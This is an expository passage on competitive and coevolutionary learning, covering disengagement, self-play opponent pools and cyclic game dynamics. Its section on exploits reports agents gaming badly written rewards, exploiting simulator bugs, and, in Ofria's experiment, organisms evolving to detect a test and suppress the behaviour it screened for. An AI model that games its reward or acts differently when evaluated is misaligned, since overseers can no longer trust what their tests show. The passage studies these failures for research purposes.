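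At first, competition pushed both populations towards more ones. In a typical run, the parasites then got so far ahead that they won every contest. All the hosts now had the same score, as did all the parasites, so selection could not favour any individual over others in its population. Both populations declined towards the levels that random mutation alone would produce, about 75 ones for the parasites and 50 for the hosts. One such episode lasted from about generation 250 to generation 500, when a lucky mutation allowed the contest to resume.

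Selection can stop the hosts from learning. When the parasites win almost every contest, a parasite that sometimes loses is especially useful because it separates the better hosts from the worse ones. But it scores lower than parasites that always win, so it leaves fewer offspring. The parasite population gradually loses the opponents from which the hosts could still learn.

Cartlidge and Bullock tried to prevent this by no longer giving the highest fitness to the parasites with the most wins. They divided each parasite's score by the best score in its generation to get a number x between 0 and 1, and set its fitness to

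f(x) = 2x/λ − x²/λ².

Fitness is highest when x = λ. With λ = 1, winning more always raises fitness. With λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins three quarters as often as the best one has a fitness of 1, while the best one has only 0.89. When Cartlidge and Bullock switched to λ = 0.75 at generation 250 of the run that had disengaged, the second long decline did not happen. When they used it from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout, and both ended up with more ones than mutation alone would have given them.

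This method can prevent disengagement but cannot reverse it. If every parasite wins every contest, they all have x = 1 and so the same fitness, whatever λ is. When λ is too low, the parasites become too easy to beat and both populations stop short of their best. Cartlidge and Bullock thought that λ should change during a run but had no successful way to adjust it automatically. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) later introduced a machine learning method for doing so, which outperformed the original on sorting networks and maze navigation.

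Cartlidge describes several alternatives. One slightly reduces the score of any parasite that wins every contest. Another adds a friendly population of hosts and rewards parasites that are easy for the friendly hosts but hard for the hostile ones. A simpler step is to have each individual face more opponents, which makes it more likely to win some contests and lose others. Keeping a population diverse is not enough on its own, because a varied group of hosts can still lose every contest against a varied group of parasites.

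Neural networks trained with PPO do not mutate, so a side that always loses would probably not get worse, but it would still not improve.

### Four contests between simulated bodies

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, had to deal with both rare rewards and runaway winners when they trained simulated bodies with PPO. The bodies were a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid with 17 powered joints. They competed one against one in four games:

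- **Run to Goal:** each agent tries to be the first to reach the opposite side.
- **You Shall Not Pass:** one agent tries to get across while the other blocks it.
- **Sumo:** each agent tries to knock the other down or push it out of the ring.
- **Kick and Defend:** one agent takes a penalty kick and the other guards the goal.

Agents generally received +1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss. In sumo, both agents also received −1,000 for a draw, so they could not avoid the penalty by staying apart.

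The agents learned moves that nobody had specifically rewarded. Blockers raised a hand to stop the runner, and the runner eventually learned to duck. One sumo agent charged, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Penalty takers darted left and right near the ball to fool the goalkeeper.

Bansal and colleagues exposed a sumo-trained humanoid to simulated gusts of wind, with no opponent present. In tests of up to 500 steps, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps in the weakest wind, compared with 179 for a humanoid that had trained alone to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. The sumo agent had practised staying upright while an opponent shoved it, and the walker had not, so the comparison does not show that competition teaches balance better than practice in wind would.

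None of these skills could have developed from wins and losses alone, because a humanoid that moves its joints at random cannot even stand. Bansal and colleagues therefore gave the agents a temporary reward at every step for basics such as standing and moving towards the goal. The reward at step t was

α × (reward for basics) + (1 − α) × (reward for the result),

where the second part counted only at the last step of the game. They lowered α steadily to 0 over the first 10–15% of training, after which only the result mattered.

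Agents that kept the extra reward throughout training became worse competitors. In sumo, these agents just stood and moved towards the centre of the ring. The goalkeeper learned to stay on its feet without defending, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of shooting. Agents whose extra reward had faded out beat them clearly. The temporary reward helped agents learn until they could sometimes win, and they then learned the remaining skills by competing.

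To get the kicker to kick from varied positions, Bansal and colleagues also had to start with a little variation and gradually add more. When the positions of the ball and players varied widely from the start of training, the kicker never learned to kick, and when they were fixed, it learned to kick only from those positions. In hide-and-seek, full variation worked from the start of training, perhaps because hiders and seekers can already move around and many layouts are easy, whereas a kicker has to learn to walk and hit a ball before any layout is easy.

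When Bansal and colleagues trained simulated ants for Run to Goal against only the latest version of their opponent, one side got ahead early and the other never recovered. Training became more stable when they drew opponents at random from older versions, which a struggling agent could still sometimes beat. They then compared four ways of choosing opponents in sumo. The table shows how often agents trained with each method beat agents trained with the other three.

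| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Newest fifth of all versions | 40% | 36% |
| Newest half of all versions | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Training only against the latest version gave the worst result for both bodies, but the best choice differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the earliest versions explain the difference. An untrained ant can still be a good opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and loses to any opponent that stays standing.

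## When do competing agents exploit flaws in their environment?

Agents that learn by competing often win in ways their designers did not expect. Sometimes they find a strategy within the intended rules, such as locking the ramps away in hide-and-seek. Sometimes they use a flaw in the simulator, such as a wall that lets an object through. And sometimes a badly written reward reinforces behavior the designer never wanted.

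A legitimate strategy can be as surprising as one that exploits a bug. Poker players usually size their bets to the pot, but the program Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017, would sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100. Noam Brown, who led its development, recalls this in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. Professionals have since adopted such bets, which the rules had always allowed.

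In the same collection, Mikayel Samvelyan describes agents exploiting a badly written reward, rather than a bug in the game, in battles based on the video game StarCraft II. His team rewarded agents for reducing an enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again instead of destroying the units.

Dharna and colleagues sort such cases mainly by whether the designer fixes them by rewriting the reward or by repairing the environment, though they admit that the line between the two is fuzzy. StarCraft agents, for example, learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle for them. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer stepped in. If the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving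 instead, Dharna and colleagues would have counted the same behaviour as gaming the reward. It seems more useful to ask what the agents relied on, in this case an unplanned handover between two pieces of software, than how the problem was fixed.

### Four exploits in hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek agents used the simulator in at least four ways that their designers had not planned. The last column of the table is partly inferred from the rules of the game.

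| Exploit | Side | What made it possible | Could the other team counter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running away for ever | Hiders | The arena had no boundary | No |
| Removing ramps | Hiders | A ramp could pass through a wall | No |
| Box surfing | Seekers | Agents could push themselves along while off the ground | Yes, by locking the boxes |
| Launching off ramps | Seekers | Running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle threw them upwards | Probably, by locking the ramps far away |

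In early versions of the game, the playing area had no boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and always won. The technology site Packt Hub reproduces a milder description, in which hiders only rarely learned to run away with a box. Both accounts can be right if the hiders learned the trick in few training runs but always won once they had.

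The seekers probably could not counter this exploit because the hiders had a 96-step head start. The two sides would then have disengaged, which could have ended the arms race before any agent built a fort.

The designers added walls around the arena and the 10-point penalty for straying too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square. A single penalty cancels ten steps of successful hiding. Dharna and colleagues suppose that the penalty was a backup in case agents got past the walls. But Baker and colleagues varied whether the outer walls were present, so in some games probably only the penalty kept the hiders in. The flaw was the missing boundary. The designers still let hiders carry boxes as shields, and hiders in the less varied arenas continued to do so.

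Hiders removed ramps from the arena by pushing them into a corner at a precise angle, which sent them through the wall. Simulators calculate motion in short time steps, so two objects can end up overlapping, and the software then pushes them apart. It may push a ramp wedged into a corner to the other side of the wall.

Removing a ramp is better for the hiders than locking it, because seekers can still climb a locked ramp. If hiders had been able to remove both ramps reliably, the arms race would probably have ended there, with no box surfing by seekers and no need for hiders to lock every box. In the smaller arena with one corner room, Baker and colleagues penalised both teams for taking an object out of the arena. Such a penalty discourages the exploit even if the error in the physics remains.

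### Why a box can surf

A real person who stands on a box and holds on to it cannot slide it steadily across the floor. To push themselves forward, they have to push backwards on the box with their feet. The box pushes them forward with equal force, so the two forces cancel for the person and the box together.

The simulator handles movement differently. When an agent chooses to move, the software applies a force directly to its body, and nothing has to push back. It does this whether or not the agent is on the ground. If an agent on top of a box grabs it and then moves, the pair accelerates at

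a = (F − f) / (m₁ + m₂),

where F is the force on the agent, f is the friction between the box and the floor, and m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the agent and the box. The box slides once F exceeds f. For a real person, the push comes from inside the pair, so F would be zero in this formula.

The hiders could counter box surfing by locking the boxes. But when a hider runs away without limit or pushes a ramp through the wall, the seekers have no counterstrategy to learn, and only the designers can restore the competition.

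Surfing could be considered legitimate play, since no rule forbade an agent to stand on a box and hold it, and the hiders had a defence. The agents knew the game only through the simulator and the reward, and neither marked any move as improper. On the other side, Dharna and colleagues argue that designers leave many constraints unstated because people would follow them from common sense or physical intuition, but an agent is bound only by what has been programmed. The designers of hide-and-seek wanted strategies that a person might try, but did not program that requirement into the game.

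The objection is right that the agents broke no rule, but that does not make the simulator accurate. Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of their six stages and also list it among the "small inaccuracies" that agents exploited. Surfing is fully valid evidence that competition can produce a long series of counter-strategies, since the hiders had to learn a new defence against it. Baker and colleagues also present the game as a source of physically grounded skills, but surfing is weak evidence for that because nobody could travel that way on a real box.

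### The designer as a third party

Every repair to the environment changes what both teams can gain, so the designer is effectively a third participant in the arms race. The designer can repair only the flaws that someone has noticed, while the teams search for strategies over hundreds of millions of games.

A new rule may also redirect a behaviour without removing it. In the food-protection game, the hiders trapped the seekers by pushing them into a corner during the preparation phase and walling them in with long boxes. To keep the hiders near the food, Baker and colleagues penalised them for being close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. They then tried the game with other versions of this penalty:

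| Penalty for being near the wall | Samples before trapping appeared | What the hiders did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | One hider stayed in the trap with the seekers |
| After preparation only | 70 billion | All the hiders got out before closing the trap |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion | Stood back and pushed the seekers with a long box |

The penalty made trapping harder, although that was not its purpose. The seekers still ended up in the corner in every version. Fixing the immobile seekers to the floor would have addressed the cause.

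*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes an experiment that Charles Ofria had to fix several times. It used digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for limited resources. Ofria wanted to eliminate every mutation that made an organism copy itself faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop copying when they received them.

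Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so some passed the test by luck and copied faster afterwards. He succeeded only when he tracked copying rates down each line of descent and removed any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors. His earlier fixes had improved a test that fast-copying organisms could still pass, but this one acted directly on the copying rate.

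### Does competition expose flaws, hide them or punish them?

Competition can reward an agent for finding a flaw, including one in its opponents. In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose extremely distant squares. Lehman and colleagues report that it evolved to play such a move immediately. The other programs ran out of memory while expanding their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, then crashed and forfeited the match. These programs could not learn, so they did not develop a counter, although their programmers could have prevented the crash by storing only the occupied squares.

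Agents also find flaws without opponents. Lehman and colleagues describe swimming creatures that Karl Sims evolved in simulation. The creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that errors built up in the physics calculation and drove them through the water at unrealistic speed. An evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game Q*bert found a bug, unknown to the game's original developers, that raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

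The idea that competition exposes flaws faster is a conjecture, and its best support is box surfing. The simulator allowed surfing from the start, but the seekers had little use for it until the hiders began locking the ramps far away. An opponent can thus give an agent a reason to exploit a flaw it would otherwise ignore. To find out whether opponents also speed up the search for flaws, researchers would have to train agents in the same simulator with and without a learning opponent and count the flaws each group finds.

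Competition can also create new ways to game a reward, because one agent's reward may depend on how others perform. Dharna and colleagues give an example from PAIRED, a training method in which one program sets tasks for two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. The task-setter's reward is

antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

This should favour tasks that the protagonist has not yet mastered but that are possible, since the antagonist can do them. The developers tried the method on a simulated robot, letting the task-setter change the resistance of its joints during an episode. The task-setter appeared to tell the two agents apart, making the task easier for the antagonist and applying stronger forces to the protagonist. The gap in scores grew, but the protagonist learned nothing useful and had no way to respond. The developers never fully worked out how the task-setter recognised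 the agents, though the two may have come to move differently.

Researchers can miss exploits when they watch only the rewards. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well while the StarCraft agents were learning to leave the control area. The team discovered the problem when it looked at the agents' behavior.

In self-play, the win rate may not reveal that agents are exploiting a flaw, because a flaw that helped both sides equally would leave it unchanged. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes a different problem that the win rate also failed to reveal. Between an agent's 8,000th and 12,000th training games, its win rate against a random player fell from 73.5% to 21.6%, while its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50%. *Territory Paint Wars* attributes the fall to both agents specialising in playing each other,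 not to a flaw in the game.

A more hopeful conjecture is that competition makes agents less likely to rely on a simulator's quirks. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained drones to race each other in simulation, then used the same policies to fly real drones. These policies transferred more reliably than policies trained alone in the same simulator. However, the racing drones were rewarded mainly for getting ahead of their rival, while the lone drones were rewarded for progress along the track, so the difference may come from the reward rather than the opponent.

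In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt the conjecture. They trained agents in simulation for a robotic version of KLASK, a tabletop game in which two players use magnets under the board to move their strikers and knock a ball into the other's goal. Policies trained with idealised motors failed immediately on the real machine, even though the researchers had varied the simulated physics during training. Transfer worked once they replaced the idealised motors with a model learned from about 12.5 minutes of recordings of the real motors. An opponent in the simulator could hardly have punished a policy for relying on unrealistic motors, because its own motors were just as unrealistic.

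## When does mutual adaptation go in circles?

Beating the latest opponent makes an agent stronger overall only if it can still beat the earlier ones. In a non-transitive game, it may not be able to, because A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with rock and always trains against its own latest version. It switches to paper, then to scissors. After the third change it is playing rock again, even though each version beat the one before it.

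Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play assumes an agent that beats the latest version of itself also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption holds in Cartlidge and Bullock's number game, where a string with 60 ones beats everything that a string with 50 ones beats. It seems to have roughly held in hide-and-seek too, since the hiders kept locking the ramps after they learned to lock every box. It failed in the invented ramp example, where the hiders dropped their defence once the attack became rare, which made the attack worthwhile again.

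In 1998, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano looked for arms races between predator and prey robots. They rewarded the predator only for catching the prey, and the prey only for escaping. According to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), Nolfi and Floreano concluded that competition does not guarantee steady improvement, because the two populations can cycle between strategies.

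### A two-choice game that spirals outwards

In rock-paper-scissors, the player jumps from one option to another. Learning algorithms usually change a policy gradually, but that does not prevent circling.

Suppose a hider chooses the left or right side of a room and a seeker searches one side. The seeker gets +1 for finding the hider and −1 otherwise, and the hider gets the opposite. Let p be the probability that the seeker searches the left side and q the probability that the hider is there. With x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, the seeker's average payoff is

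f(x, y) = xy.

At the equilibrium, both players choose at random, so x = y = 0. The seeker tries to raise f and the hider tries to lower it. If both adjust at the same time by a step of size h along the slope of f, then

new x = x + hy,
new y = y − hx.

Squaring and adding these gives the new squared distance from the equilibrium:

(x + hy)² + (y − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

The terms containing xy cancel, so every step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + h². The table starts with a seeker that searches the left side 70% of the time and a hider that chooses at random, with h = 0.5.

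| Step | x (seeker) | y (hider) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.300 | −0.400 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.100 | −0.550 | 0.313 |
| 4 | −0.175 | −0.600 | 0.391 |
| 5 | −0.475 | −0.513 | 0.488 |

The hider first moves away from the left, where the seeker looks too often. The seeker follows it to the right, and by step 5 the hider has begun to move back towards the left. Each player improves against the other's current policy, but both get further from the equilibrium. At step 10, the formula gives the hider a 111% chance of choosing the left. In a real game the probability would stop at 100%, and the players would then keep swinging between the two sides.

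Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. With h = 0.1, one full turn takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%. With h = 0.01, it takes about 628 steps and increases the distance by 3%.

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) analysed this game in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* to explain why a pair of competing image networks is hard to train. They also let the players take turns, so that the second responds to the first's new value. Play then circles the equilibrium without reaching it or spiralling outwards. In the example above, the players stay on an ellipse because x² + y² + hxy is constant. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) extends the comparison to games with many variables and the same product form of payoff. Simultaneous steps diverge at any step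 size, while alternating steps stay bounded if they are small enough.

The average of all past play can converge even when the current policy does not. Gidel and colleagues show that with alternating steps, x and y keep circling, but their averages over time approach zero. For games with an equilibrium that uses every option, *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that the error of the average shrinks at least as fast as 1/T, where T is the number of steps. With simultaneous steps and no limits on x and y, the averages diverge too.

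### Why the circle does not close in on the equilibrium

As the step size shrinks towards zero, the outward drift disappears and the path becomes a circle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that something similar happens for a large family of learning rules. In these rules, each player keeps a running total of what every option would have earned, then chooses the mixture of options with the highest total after subtracting a penalty for relying on a single option. Different penalties give different rules, including a standard model of natural selection.

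Their theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of options, when both players learn continuously and some equilibrium gives every option a positive probability. From almost every starting point, play then returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where it began. The two players may use different penalties. The result extends to networks of players who compete in pairs.

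The proof relies on two facts about the differences between the players' running totals. First, learning can stretch or bend a cloud of possible starting points but cannot change its volume, so the cloud cannot shrink to a single point. Second, a quantity that stays constant during play, which is x² + y² in the left-right game, keeps these differences bounded. A theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 then implies that almost every path keeps returning near its start.

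The players gradually abandon any option that isn't part of an equilibrium, and they may circle among the rest. Play is certain to settle if the game has only one equilibrium and each player uses a single option in it. This may be why the race ended on its own in the smaller hide-and-seek arena, where the hiders have no reason to change once they have shut themselves in with the ramp.

A player whose strategy circles forever can still do well on average. Mertikopoulos and colleagues measure a player's regret, which is how much more it would have earned per unit of time with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Under their learning rules, regret falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed, whatever the opponent does. A player can therefore do almost as well over the whole run as it would have with any fixed strategy, even if its policy at any moment is easy to exploit.

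The theorem does not directly cover the agents in the previous sections, because PPO takes finite steps, learns from noisy samples and adjusts a neural network. Finite steps can make matters worse, as in the table above. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) tested several methods on rock-paper-scissors, measuring distance from the equilibrium with a statistic that is zero when two distributions match. With a plain evolution strategy, which tries random variations and shifts towards the ones that score better, the distance rose from about 0.079 to 0.088. A gradient method that damps the rotation got to within 0.00001 of the equilibrium on the same measure.

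### Separating skill from cycles

Most games reward skill as well as the right choice against a particular opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues showed how to separate the two in a symmetric zero-sum game, where both players have the same options. Let φ(v, w) be agent v's score against agent w, so that φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). Give each agent a rating f(v), equal to its average score against the whole pool of agents. Then

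φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w),

where c is whatever the ratings do not explain. The part in square brackets is transitive, because the agent with the higher rating always comes out ahead. The remainder c is cyclic: each agent's average score in it is exactly zero, so any gain against some opponents comes with an equal loss against others.

Suppose A beats B by 2 points, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 1. If we count each agent as tying with itself, A's average margin is (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1, B's is 0, and C's is −1.

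| Match | Score | Explained by ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| B against C | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| A against C | +1 | +2 | −1 |

The cyclic part is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which C beats A, but the results don't show this because A's advantage in skill is larger. If the three agents were closer in skill, with ratings of 1/3, 0 and −1/3, the same cyclic part would make C beat A by 1/3 of a point. So agents of very different skill can appear to have a clear ranking even when evenly matched agents in the same game would beat each other in a cycle. Self-play produces evenly matched agents, which keeps the learning signal strong but also makes the cyclic part matter more.

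The ratings depend on which agents are in the pool. Adding many copies of C would raise B's rating more than A's, because B beats C by a larger margin than A does. The split therefore depends on the population as well as the game.

### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game as a simple example of a purely cyclic game. Each agent is a point in a disc, with coordinates (v₁, v₂), and scores

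φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

against an agent at (w₁, w₂). An agent beats every opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. The agent at the centre ties with everyone.

Suppose self-play starts at (1, 0) and always moves to the best response on the edge of the disc. It goes to (0, −1), then (−1, 0), then (0, 1), and back to (1, 0). Each version beats the previous one by the largest possible margin. But (−1, 0) ties with the original agent, and (0, 1) loses to it.

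The same rules can also produce a clear ranking. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) proved in *On the Limitations of Elo* that, apart from borderline cases, a single cycle runs through all the agents if they surround the centre, and the agents can be ranked from best to worst if they all lie to one side of it. For example, three agents 30 degrees apart form a ranking, while three agents 120 degrees apart form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A researcher who has seen only part of a cycle may therefore mistake it for progress.

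Bertrand and colleagues also showed that any table of results in a symmetric zero-sum game is equivalent to a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive. When they fitted their model to online chess games between strong players, chess looked transitive once they included only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times. Tournament results in the video game StarCraft II also had a strong transitive part, but they looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times.

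In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of decomposition to study learning. They look for coordinates in which the best direction for an agent to change depends only on its opponent's position, which leads to a sum of disc games. They then apply the replicator equation, a model of evolution in which types that score above average become more common. In the new coordinates, the population behaves like a set of linked oscillators that keep returning near their starting state. This description is exact if a finite number of disc games can represent the original game, and approximate otherwise.

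Lechon-Alonso and colleagues extend the recurrence result from a short list of options to agents with continuously varying traits. They conclude that evolution is not, in general, optimisation. The population always shifts towards the types that are currently winning, but no fixed measure of quality has to rise. Their analysis assumes a symmetric game, whereas hide-and-seek gives the two sides different roles. Researchers can make such a game symmetric by having each agent play both roles and adding up the results.

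### The spinning top

If cycles are so common, it is puzzling that self-play works so well in chess and Go. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They arrange all the strategies in a game by strength, with the weakest at the bottom, and the width at each height shows how many styles of play beat one another in cycles. They propose that games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top, narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play almost perfectly or to lose to everyone, and wide in the middle because there are many ways to be mediocre.

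*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proves that the middle skill levels of a game can contain very long cycles of strategies. If each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves before the result is decided, the game contains a cycle of at least 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down). The proof constructs such a cycle by giving each strategy a number, which it encodes in its opening moves. Each strategy then reads its opponent's number, looks up in a shared table which of the two should win, and plays to win or lose accordingly.

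In tic-tac-toe, players can exchange 5.58 bits of information through their moves before the result is decided, which is enough for 47 strategies with any pattern of wins and losses among them. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Ten minutes of StarCraft, Dota or Quake allow at least 36,000 bits. The formula gives only a minimum cycle length. Rock-paper-scissors allows no bits, because the first move decides the result, but it still has a cycle of three strategies.

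The strategies in these long cycles spend the opening spelling out a number and may then lose on purpose. They must be fairly weak, so the cycles are well below the top. But the theorem does not show that the top is narrow. For that, Czarnecki and colleagues relied on experiments with nine games, including Go on a 3 × 3 board, Connect Four and StarCraft II.

For most of the games, the researchers created about 1,000 agents, including some that tried to lose, by varying how far ahead a search program looked and the random choices it made. They then computed the equilibrium among the agents, grouped the agents it used, removed that group, and repeated the process with the rest. A large group means that many styles counter one another at that level, while an agent that beats all the others remaining forms a group of one.

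The groups were largest at medium strength and smaller towards the weakest and strongest levels. Games designed for theory rather than enjoyment did not follow this pattern. In Blotto, where players secretly divide troops between several battlefields, the groups kept growing with strength because the best players must choose unpredictably among more and more options.

The main weakness of this evidence is the choice of agents. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies, and 1,000 variants of two search programs may not represent them well. Czarnecki and colleagues tried to cover all levels of strength but acknowledge that their sampling may not have been uniform. If it produced more varied agents at medium strength, the groups there would be larger for that reason alone.

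### Measurements from human games

Human games avoid this problem because the players were not built for the experiment. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used more than a billion games from two online chess sites. They sorted players by Elo rating, a number used to predict how often one player will beat another, and treated each narrow band of ratings as one strategy. They measured the groups as Czarnecki and colleagues had done, and also counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles passing through each band.

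In every year Sanjaya and colleagues examined, both measures peaked between ratings of about 1300 and 1700, which is also where most players are. They suggest that players get stuck there because they meet so many styles that can counter their own. But most players would probably have middling ratings even without cycles, so the overlap is weak evidence for this explanation.

A rating band averages over thousands of people who play differently, so it is not really a strategy. Neighbouring bands score close to 50% against each other, so chance alone can reverse a result and create an apparent cycle. Where two bands had never met, Sanjaya and colleagues used the result predicted by their ratings, which is transitive by definition. If these gaps were mostly among very weak and very strong players, filling them this way would have removed cycles at the skill levels where the theory expects few.

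*JiangJun* (2023) found the same spinning-top shape in over 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The chess data of Bertrand and colleagues also fit this shape, because they came from strong players, among whom cycles should be rare. But those data cannot show whether cycles are more common at middling skill levels. The spinning top plausibly describes several popular games, but none of this evidence shows that it also describes simulated worlds such as hide-and-seek.

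### Do arms races run out of new strategies?

In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) call for learning systems that keep generating new experience for themselves, with each innovation opening the way to others. Arms races do this for a while, but the researchers argue that as players improve in a two-player zero-sum game, they are left with a small set of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The players may keep changing, but they encounter little that is new.

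Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues therefore look beyond two-player zero-sum games. Agents that recognise one another can form alliances, cheat, detect cheating and learn by imitation. Groups can also begin to act as units, as cells did when they formed bodies. The researchers think a combination of such processes could keep innovation going, but acknowledge that current multi-agent algorithms have not achieved this.

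One reply is that a richer environment gives competing agents more to discover. The hide-and-seek results partly support this, because the agents went through more stages when the arena had interior walls and spare boxes. Go and StarCraft may have more strategies at intermediate skill levels than any training run could explore. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' argument would then apply only to agents much closer to perfect play.

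But adding objects only delays the end of the arms race. Once the hiders had locked every box and ramp, the researchers expected no seventh stage. For the race to continue in the same game, someone would have to keep adding to the environment, or the agents would need unlimited ways to change it.

Agents can also reach an equilibrium while a game still has strategies left to discover. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if players could always force a tie, the equilibrium would be trivial to find, yet the game could still contain rich strategies and counter-strategies. Agents trained only to avoid losing would have no incentive to look for them, whereas agents trained to exploit weaker opponents would. So how soon agents stop finding new strategies depends partly on what the training rewards, as well as on the game.

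Cycles have some value because they can keep several strategies in use and stop a population from settling on one too early. But as Shi and colleagues note, a good strategy may look bad at the wrong point in the cycle and disappear.

### Cycling and forgetting

A learner may also lose to an old opponent because it has forgotten how to beat that opponent, even though it could have kept the counter-strategy. Training on recent games changes the same weights that produced the old behaviour, and if no recent opponent tests that behaviour, nothing restores it. By contrast, a rock-paper-scissors player that returns to rock has not necessarily forgotten anything, since rock is the correct answer to scissors.

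Cycling and forgetting are easy to confuse. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes them together, as cycles in which agents may forget how to beat their earlier versions. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase and evade each other, lists them as separate failures of simple self-play, along with the collapse of one side.

Agents can go in circles because they forget how to beat old opponents, or because no single policy beats both the old opponent and the new one. Hiders with enough time can lock both the ramps and the boxes in the same game, so hiders that learn to lock boxes but stop locking ramps may have forgotten. In rock-paper-scissors, no single option beats both rock and scissors, so even a player with a perfect memory would go in circles if it always chose the best response to its latest opponent.

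In *Territory Paint Wars*, an agent's win rate against a random player fell to 21.6%. This looks more like lost skill than cycling, because the random player never changed and the agent had previously beaten it in most games. In a fair zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy does at least as well on average as any opponent it plays. So unless most of the other games were draws, the two agents were far from an equilibrium of the full game, although *Territory Paint Wars* describes the result as a Nash equilibrium between two narrowly specialised policies. At best, they had reached a point where neither could easily improve against the other.

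Forgetting can also create a cycle that the game does not require. If the hiders forget how to deal with ramps, the seekers gain by using them again, and the hiders have to relearn the defence. To find out whether forgetting or the game is causing a cycle, researchers can train a copy of the agent against the old and new opponents together. If the copy learns to beat both, the original had probably forgotten something it could have retained, and practising against old opponents addresses the problem directly. If the game is causing the cycle, such practice helps only if it moves the learner towards a mixture of strategies.

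## How does training against past opponents help?

An agent that trains only against its rival's latest policy may lose its defences against older ones. A common remedy is to keep an opponent pool, a set of policies saved during training that the agent continues to play against. Bansal and colleagues trained their simulated ants more stably this way. Researchers have since used several versions, which differ mainly in how often the learner faces each saved policy.

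### From the latest opponent to the average opponent

Latest-opponent self-play is a simple loop: train a new policy to beat the current one, put it in the current one's place, and repeat.

Fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951, replaces the latest opponent with the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In each round, a player finds the best response to that average and adds the response to its own record. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, write the update as

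new average = k/(k + 1) × old average + 1/(k + 1) × best response,

where k is the number of rounds so far. The table follows two players who both start with rock. When two options are equally good, they take the one they did not just play.

| Rounds so far | Average play (rock, paper, scissors) | Best response | What the response earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Paper | 1/2 |
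| 3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | Paper or scissors | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | Scissors | 1/4 |
| 10 | 4/10, 3/10, 3/10 | Paper | 1/10 |
| 100 | 34/100, 33/100, 33/100 | Paper | 1/100 |

The players never stop cycling through three rounds of scissors, three of rock and three of paper. But each round changes their average play less than the one before, and the average approaches the equilibrium.

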